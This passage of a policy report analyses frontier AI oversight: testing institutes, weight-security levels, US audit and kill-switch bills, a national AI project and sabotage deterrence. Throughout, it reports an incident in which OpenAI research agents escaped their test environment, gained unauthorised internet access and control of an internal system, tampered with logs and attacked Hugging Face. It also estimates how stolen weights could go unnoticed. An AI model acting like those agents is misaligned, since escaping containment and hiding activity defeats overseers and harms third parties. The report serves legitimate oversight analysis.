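China has no central institute of this kind. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight as spread among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other bodies. The Cyberspace Administration has recently called for safety testing, ways to trace models, and safeguards against loss of control.

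Chinese government agencies have much more power over companies than CAISI or UK AISI has, but some lack the expertise to use it well. Many of China's best evaluators work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's newest model or its internal records. The government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the planning agency to Chinese AI companies to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. These officials have the authority to give orders but may need outside help to judge when an order is necessary.

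Testing before release is especially important in China because its leading companies often publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The company Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are preparing a scheme that sorts models into three zones. Developers could publish green models in full, release yellow ones in stages with special access for vetted researchers, and hold back red ones until a review was complete.

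### What it would take to warn a government in time

An institute needs access to models before release and while companies are using them internally. Existing agreements provide a good deal of access before release but don't guarantee it during internal use. Testing need not delay a release if it runs alongside the company's own checks. Under Gan's model of the value of a head start, even a full 30-day delay would lower an even chance of beating a rival only to about 48 per cent.

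The institute also needs experts with security clearances, because part of the American test is classified and the most worrying results will be too. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that such people could easily earn more at private companies. Assuming each expert costs $300,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation would pay for 33 people. A House committee has approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI's present budget. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew the right figure.

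An institute with its own compute could run long tests without asking the developer for capacity. Renting 64 advanced chips for a year would cost about $1.7 million, assuming a price of $3 per chip per hour. Even CAISI could afford that, but the chips would only help with models whose weights the institute holds. With most commercial models, testers send their questions to the company's servers. Moving the weights to a government laboratory would make the tests more private, but it would also give spies another place to steal them from.

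No federal law requires AI companies to report accidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed such laws. Collecting incident reports in a database with a small staff might cost a few million dollars a year. Interpreting them through full investigations would cost more. The National Transportation Safety Board spends about $140 million a year. An AI board could start much smaller, since METR and Redwood produced useful findings about the Hugging Face breach with three people in six days, which was possible because OpenAI gave them access.

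### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model from early training, instead of first seeing it a few weeks before release. The evaluator could see an alert like the one OpenAI's staff received on June 27 and ask why the test was still running. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such evaluators.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since four evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House Accord would cost $7.2 million a year at the same assumed $300,000 each. The terms are harder to settle, because an evaluator needs to see models that only employees use, along with records of what those models did, and must be free to tell the government about an emergency without asking the company first. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the access of the evaluation firms they now invite, or do without their evaluations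 altogether.

Evaluation would also give 24 more people knowledge worth stealing. They could work on company machines and take nothing out with them, but a government would have to vet them as carefully as it vets its own staff.

### Keeping model weights from thieves

A warning loses most of its value if a rival government already has the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND defined five levels of security according to the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop:

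| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and company insiders | $1 million, 10 people and several months |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | $10 million, 100 people and a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion, 1,000 people and several years |

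Anthropic's 2023 requirement, which excluded state-backed attackers, corresponds roughly to level 3. Frontier models probably attract attackers of the two higher kinds. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks it is "entirely possible" that China is stealing weights from American companies and so has fuller access to their models than the US government does. He offers no evidence of a particular theft, but the lack of a known case is only slightly reassuring because an owner can easily miss the theft of a copy.

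One defence is to limit how much data can leave the building. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours through a one-gigabit-per-second connection. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days, which would give guards time to notice. This works for a model that only a few researchers use. But a service that sends customers a trillion tokens a day already transmits about four terabytes of text, so a thief's copy could go unnoticed.

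No reliable public estimate exists of what level 5 would cost. Much of the cost would come from slower research, because staff would have to work on isolated computers and ask permission for things they now do in seconds. If only one company adopted level 5, it would fall behind its rivals, while much of the benefit would go to the public. That is a good argument for the government to pay part of the cost or impose the same standard on every frontier company. The threat intelligence and staff vetting offered in the June memorandum would neither cover part of the cost nor set a common standard.

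### Testers who depend on the companies they test

An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid annoying the companies. If it publishes an embarrassing result, they may provide the next model late or not at all. A company can also decline a test that it expects to fail, and the public may never learn of the refusal. Private evaluators have the further problem that the company pays them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies select.

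UK AISI's record suggests that this dependence can be tolerable. The findings about Astra were unflattering and came out in the same month as the model. OpenAI and Anthropic list the institute's discoveries in their own safety documents, which suggests they find its work useful. The companies also want things that only a government has, such as classified knowledge of what foreign hackers are doing. These incentives encourage cooperation in ordinary times, but they may not hold when a test threatens a product worth billions of dollars, and outsiders cannot tell how many tests never took place.

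In the American case, the administration, not the companies, stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments, while OpenAI was asking for more money and support for the center. A legal right of access would not have prevented that. An institute also needs protection from its own government, perhaps through a director with a fixed term and a duty to report to Congress.

Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors. An agency seems better, since the companies would control the association. The US government could also refuse to buy models that CAISI had not examined, which would give the institute some leverage without a licensing law. Britain has less leverage because it is a smaller customer and the leading developers are abroad. If those developers stopped cooperating, UK AISI could still test open-weight models without anyone's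 permission, but it would then be giving warnings months after the most capable closed models had come into use.

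## Laws and bills on audits, incident reports, licences and emergency shutdown

The British and American testing institutes have to ask companies for access because no law lets them demand it. A legislature can require companies to open their records, report accidents, get permission before releasing a model, or switch one off. By early December 2026, the European Union and several American states had enacted rules for frontier models. Congress had many pending bills but had passed none.

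### What is law and what is only proposed

Members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI told the public about its part in the Hugging Face breach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The table compares both bills, as introduced, with three existing laws:

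| Measure | Who must comply | What triggers a duty | What the authority may order | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Reaching the threshold; a serious incident | Safety measures, limits on sale, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
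| California SB 53 (law) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | A new model; a critical safety incident, reportable within 15 days | No shutdown power | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (law, in effect from January 1, 2027) | Large developers, with similar thresholds | Registration; a safety incident, reportable within 72 hours | No shutdown power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
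| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties for bigger spenders | A new model; a yearly audit; a critical safety incident, reportable within 72 hours | The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Companies that offer others a system costing over $100 million to train and earned $500 million from it the year before | Running such a system; a covered incident, reportable within 15 days | The homeland security secretary may order limits or a shutdown | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |

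Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups it with the California and New York laws as a state frontier-safety statute. In Congress, the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would also impose mandatory requirements, according to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026).

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a company sells a model to both the public and an army, the model must meet the Act's rules for its public use, but EU officials have no say over how the army uses it. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that it would have covered the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

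California's fine is small for the companies it targets. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The law probably works mainly through the publicity that a violation would bring.

Thresholds also go out of date. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier for rented computing, $100 million buys about 33 million hours, enough for roughly 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. If computing became half as expensive, the same sum would buy twice as many operations, and the Kill Switch Act would miss some models that it covers today. Officials would have to update its definitions every year. Under the FRONTIER Act they could only raise the thresholds, although better training methods may soon let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

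### How each tool works

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, and needs access to its records, staff and systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed its own published safety rules. A developer that had spent $10 billion would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether those rules were good enough. Both requirements would apply only to developers that also met a revenue test. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften the findings first. Under the White House Accord, auditors report only to the company's board.

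The company would still choose and pay its verifier, so lenient verifiers would find clients more easily. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved too dangerous. But the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so punishing them would depend mostly on officials, who may notice a mistake only after it has caused damage.

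The bill's standard is also loose, because a developer meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, or 100 deaths on average. A verifier could approve it after estimating that its medical uses would save 200 lives, even though the estimates of both risk and benefit would be little better than guesses.

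An incident report requires less outside expertise, but someone at the company must notice the incident and recognise that the law covers it. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Its 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when a developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Neither federal bill would require a company to warn the victim, so Hugging Face would have depended on officials to warn it.

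Under a licensing system, a company needs an official's approval before it can release a model, rather than being free to release it by default. The official needs evidence about the model before the public has used it, and a standard for refusing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create something close to a licence. It would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

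The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model, but it would not let officials refuse a company because its model is unsafe. In September, Senate negotiators were considering something between registration and a licence. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release.

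Officials need more information in less time for a shutdown order than for the other measures. They must know which model is causing the danger, where it runs and who depends on it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company would stop or limit the model, preserve its weights and activity records, and tell users. The government would then check that the company had complied, inspecting the site if necessary.

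### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The text that Lieu posted is dated July 13, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. Its drafters could not have adapted it to the breach, so the breach is a fair test of the bill.

**Training cost.** To qualify, a system must have been trained with computing worth more than $100 million. OpenAI doesn't publish its training costs, but Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that, so GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly meets this requirement. The unreleased research model probably does too. If OpenAI made it by training an existing model further, whether it qualifies could depend on whether the earlier training counts, which the bill does not specify.

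**Systems offered to third parties.** OpenAI had offered GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but not the research model, and the bill's text does not make clear whether it covers unreleased models. The definition of a covered company includes an offer to third parties, but the definition of a covered technology mentions only the cost of training. A company that qualified through one product might therefore have duties for all its expensive models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems offered to others.

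The company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. For a breach in July 2026, that year is 2025, when OpenAI was selling neither model. If the $500 million must come from each model separately, the bill would miss every new model until at least the January after its release, by which time its developer may have replaced it. If revenue from older models counts, OpenAI meets the threshold, because its older models brought in far more than $500 million in 2025. Congress probably wouldn't intend the narrower reading, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue for it.

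Under the bill, an event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation". The government could argue that the breach still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. Hugging Face also had not agreed to be part of a test. But OpenAI could rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

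If the testing exclusion did not apply, the bill would fairly easily cover the incident. Nobody died, and there is no public evidence that the damage came near the bill's $100 million threshold, but the bill also covers concealing activity from a monitoring system and pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Some of the agents had tried to tamper with logs, and OpenAI had not told any of them to attack Hugging Face.

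The bill as introduced probably would not have covered the breach, because of the testing exclusion. Even the government's best argument that it did would have been a poor basis for an order that officials had to issue within hours. The sponsors could fix this by excluding a model's behaviour only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

They should also shorten the reporting deadline. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident and makes no exception for tests, though it does not define the term. The table assumes that each of OpenAI's early warnings would have counted under both bills:

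| What OpenAI noticed | Date | Report due under the Kill Switch Act | Report due under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching the internet without permission | About May 26 | June 10 | May 29 |
| An alert from a monitoring tool | June 27 | July 12 | June 30 |
| Agents in control of an internal system | July 5 | July 20 | July 8 |

The attack began on July 11. Under the 72-hour rule, the government would have received all three reports before then, but under the 15-day rule it would have received only the first. An early report would have helped only if somebody in government had read it and called OpenAI.

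### Preparing for an emergency

No federal law clearly says who may shut down a dangerous model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls, which it had to interpret broadly to cover the case. The Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the secretary of homeland security, who would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the commerce secretary.

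Passing both bills unchanged could leave the two departments in conflict. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so a company could argue that a homeland security order was unenforceable.

The bills also differ in when officials could act. Homeland Security could issue an order only after a covered incident had occurred. Commerce could act before any harm, but only against a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Neither power covers a serious warning sign that is not yet an incident and does not indicate a risk on that scale.

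Both bills let the order take effect before an appeal. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the request is denied if the department does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days at most, and the secretary must justify it at a hearing if the company asks for one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after re-examining the facts. These time limits are a sensible protection against an official who makes a mistake or wants to punish a company.

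A company can quickly switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. The Kill Switch Act also calls for officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. Access to an earlier version would matter to a hospital that had built its records system on the model. But no company can switch off weights that other people have downloaded or stolen, or a copy that an agent has installed of itself on somebody else's machine. To remove such copies, defenders would have to find and clean each machine.

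A military copy of an AI model would need its own shutdown switch, and rules about who may use it, because Trump's June memorandum does not let agencies leave the power to shut the model down with the company.

Nobody will know whether a shutdown plan works until people have practised it. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise every two years. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that would administer the Kill Switch Act, ran a four-hour exercise with AI companies on a simulated security incident. Neither bill requires drills. A useful drill would start with an ambiguous weekend alert, like the one OpenAI's staff received on Saturday, June 27, and measure how long staff took to reach someone with authority to stop the model. It would also test whether important customers could work without the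 model.

Legislators can prepare by writing bills before they need them. Wiblin expects that after another shocking incident the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater, while the typical legislator in the debate would know much less about AI. The 2008 financial crisis shows the risk of drafting in a hurry. The Treasury's first proposal for a $700 billion rescue was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress added oversight, but it had only two weeks. According to Lau and colleagues, a new cross-party group in the House, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus could start by keeping a finished bill ready.

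### Incumbents, state laws and China

Some critics fear that regulation will protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor cannot, and it can help write the rules. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. OpenAI's interest in the rules is a reason to read the blueprint closely, though it does not make the blueprint bad.

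The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that it exempts start-ups from its most expensive duties. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the Republican Scott Franklin said it would affect only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The numbers mostly support him. If an audit costs $5 million a year, it would add 1.5 per cent to the yearly AI spending of the smallest company that needs one, and 0.15 per cent for a company that spends ten times as much. The difference favours large companies but is unlikely to put smaller ones out of business.

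The objection is much stronger against licences. An official who can delay a release can keep a small company's only product off the market, while a large company has others to sell. A licensing law would need deadlines for decisions, published standards and a quick appeals process. Even then, existing companies would have an advantage if the regulator relied on their staff for expertise.

Federal rules may also displace stronger state rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI. The bill's June draft was called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for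 frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping pre-emption.

Supporters want one national standard so that companies don't have to follow 50 different ones. The federal standard would be stricter than California's in some respects, since it has a shorter reporting deadline and covers incidents without injuries. State attorneys general could help enforce it. But states could no longer respond first when a new danger appeared, and Congress is slow to amend its laws.

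The bill also does not delay pre-emption, even though it would give companies a year to publish their safety frameworks and the government 180 days to set up incident reporting. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its rules months before the federal ones began. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

Congress has already rejected a broader form of pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum, overriding only weaker state laws. Lieu also wants a federal minimum. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November, so the bill may lose its Republican co-author if it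 is revised.

Audits and incident reports take some staff time but do not limit how fast a company trains its models, which weakens the remaining objection that limits will hand China the lead. Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Her argument supports a single standard more than no standard.

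A shutdown could use up more of the American lead over China. If that lead is about seven months, a 45-day order would use up about a fifth of the affected company's lead, and a 90-day order after it would bring the total to almost two thirds. The national lead would shrink less, because other American companies could continue. The objection that regulation would shrink the lead is a serious one against a general pause, and the answer depends on whether China would pause too. The objection is weak against laws that make companies protect their model weights, since a stolen model would give China the lead directly.

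### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259–173 in the House, with a few seats undecided, and 56–44 in the Senate. AI helped them as an election issue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice.

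President Trump can still veto what the new Congress passes, and in September he suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI because existing powers were adequate. Suppose every Democrat supports a bill:

| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

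It should be possible to find four Republican senators to support a bill, since several have led efforts to regulate AI. A veto override is much less likely. Wiblin thinks that to get enough votes for an override, Congress would currently have to weaken a bill until it was not especially useful.

He suggests several ways around a veto. Congress could attach AI measures to bills that the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill, or question company staff under oath. Senators could hold up nominees. A few modest measures, including protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports and kill switches, might win enough Republican votes to override a veto.

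Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, but it was still in committee in late November. Waiting until the last days would be risky, because if a bill reaches the president fewer than ten days before Congress adjourns for good, not counting Sundays, he can block it by not signing it, and Congress cannot override him. If the bill hasn't passed by January 3, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House.

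State governments may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Each new state law would give companies another reason to want a federal standard, and Congress would give up more by agreeing to override the states.

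## Proposals for a government AI project and for deterrence by sabotage

Laws on audits, incident reports and shutdowns leave private companies in charge of building frontier models. Two other strategies rely on national power. In one, the US government would run the leading AI project itself and try to reach superintelligence before China. In the other, each country would try to deter the other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its project if it came close.

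### The case for an American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a state-led project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He wrote that superintelligence would "give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*). He also thought that AI companies guarded their research so badly that China would steal it, and that no start-up should control such a powerful technology. He therefore expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, probably by working through the existing companies. He thought a secure lead would let the United States spend some months on safety.

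In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The methods it suggested were more ordinary than the name implies, and included long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for AI in defence supplies. Congress has not created such a programme.

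### What the government has done since

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to the proposed government AI project. In the order, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He directed the Energy Department to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train AI models for research in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. The following month, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to take part.

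The mission applies AI to science and doesn't try to build the first superintelligence. The companies kept their own models and went on competing. The mission gives the government more experience running large AI systems, but it does nothing about the domestic race or the security of the companies' model weights.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of how far the government can direct a company it does not own. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. He threatened either to compel the company under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally uses against suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. The threats were hard to reconcile, since compelling the company implied that the military needed its models, while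 the supply chain label implied that the military could not use them safely.

Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon applied the label, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

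So the government could punish Anthropic but could not quickly make it change its terms. Instead, the government got the service from a competitor. It could not have done so if a single national project had been the only supplier.

### What a single project would fix and what it would worsen

Merging the frontier companies would end the commercial competition that causes much of their haste in Gan's model. The managers of a single project could not cite a domestic rival as a reason to cut a test short. This works only if the project replaces the companies, because one that ran alongside them would add another competitor.

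A government project might also be more secure, because the government could vet everyone involved, isolate the computers and pay for protection that no company would buy on its own. But Katzke and Futerman point out that such restrictions may drive away talented researchers, and that putting the work in one place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes that even security as strict as wartime Los Alamos's would not stop key ideas from leaking, so rival teams would stay close behind. If he is right, the United States could not count on a lead of several months to use for safety work, and that lead is a large part of the case for the project.

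A national project would probably worsen the international AI race. The Chinese government would have difficulty seeing a programme named after the Manhattan Project as a business, which is how it can regard a chatbot company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would increase existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Concentration of power is the most serious domestic objection. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it an advantage over everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would make a successful coup far more likely. Today a president who gives an illegal order needs soldiers and officials to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. An AI system would refuse only if its developers had built it to put constitutional principles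 above its operators' instructions.

Supporters of a national project can fairly reply that leaving superintelligence to a company concentrates power in even fewer hands. A president answers to voters, Congress and the courts, while a chief executive answers mainly to a board. But a secret crash programme would weaken these checks, because judges and most members of Congress would not know what it was doing. The Anthropic dispute, by contrast, was public, and the company could take it to court. A government that wanted a national project would need to settle beforehand who could inspect it, who could stop it and whose orders its models would refuse.

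### The Manhattan trap

In their main argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing and contend that those premises make a race self-defeating.

The first premise is that superintelligence gives the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. This requires its abilities to improve very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It must also be able to overcome nuclear deterrence, or a weaker state could still threaten to retaliate. The second premise is that governments understand this advantage and care above all about their own survival. Otherwise, China would have no reason to race, and the United States would not need to develop superintelligence first.

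If both premises hold, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence and may attack it before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid a high risk of war:

- The rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean, which contradicts the second premise.
- The United States hides its progress, which is unlikely given the data centres, electricity and staff involved.
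- The rivals think they might win, which requires such a close race that nobody has time to spare for safety.

China is close enough behind the United States that its present position looks most like the third. Spying doesn't remove the problem, because if China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

A project that avoided war could still lose control of its system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the danger is greater if the first premise is true. A system that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the very fast progress it requires would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the project kept control, the concentration of power could destroy the liberal democracy that the project was meant to protect.

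They conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even quite poor verification would be enough.

The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is the value of 0 they assign to being left behind. Under their first premise, the state left behind would be at its rival's mercy, which should be much worse than taking part in a race. If the value is −20 instead, the required confidence rises from 11 to about 72 per cent. They argue well that both states would prefer restraint, but they probably understate how much inspection restraint would need.

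Another of their examples shows why a state that fears superintelligence may still build it. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

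In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), restraint becomes stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan objects that the model describes a choice made before a race starts, and expects that even a smaller AI disaster would not slow a race already under way. Together these arguments favour seeking an agreement early, since fear of disaster may no longer restrain governments later.

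### Deterrence by threatening a rival's project

Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of war might be enough to enforce an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would add an explicit threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce a dominant AI, and that states expecting this would hold back. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to act before a rival has finished, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from building a bomb.

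"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) as both a prediction and a policy. It predicts that states will threaten one another's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and it proposes making those threats more orderly through agreed limits, inspections and a clear sequence of responses. For the policy to work, a state must be able to detect a dangerous project, recognise when it has gone too far, and stop it without starting a larger war.

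#### Detecting the project

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find a rival's progress harder to follow than the proposal assumes. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing before the Hugging Face breach, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that spies already target AI companies and that most companies protect their information poorly. They add that states in a race would misjudge each other's progress with or without MAIM. Both points are fair, but a policy that authorises attacks makes a misjudgement more dangerous.

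Inspections could provide better information, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. A state would use the threat to secure inspections, but the threat isn't credible until inspections allow the state to detect breaches. The state could threaten its rival's other assets to force it to admit inspectors, but that would be blackmail and could itself lead to war.

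Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, according to Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. Chinese officials could therefore have good information about American work and still fail to see it as a threat. *Against racing to AGI* makes the general point that MAIM can restrain the important decision-makers only if they already believe in it.

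#### Recognising the red line

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no equivalent. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose "intelligence recursion" as the red line, meaning AI systems carrying out AI research with no human involvement.

MIRI objects that companies will approach this point gradually. Each new model does slightly more of the research, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A company that only wants to improve its programming tools may also produce a better AI researcher. If recursion led to superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would recognise it too late.

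Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this stage at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney cites Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are probably more cautious because they don't know what would get them shot down.

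Vagueness works less well for AI research than for borders. A pilot knows when he is approaching a border, but companies automate a little more of their research every month for ordinary commercial reasons, so governments might cross a rival's line without knowing it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That line would be far easier to monitor, but it would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

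#### Making the threat credible

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project. If the state stops, it loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage.

Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 10. If sabotage stops 80% of attempts, trying still has an average gain of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, compared with zero for not trying. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to deter the attempt, unless the state also feared losing something besides the project.

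MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers can resume work from earlier versions of their models, and their computers are spread over many sites. In the planning exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both carried on at a slower pace.

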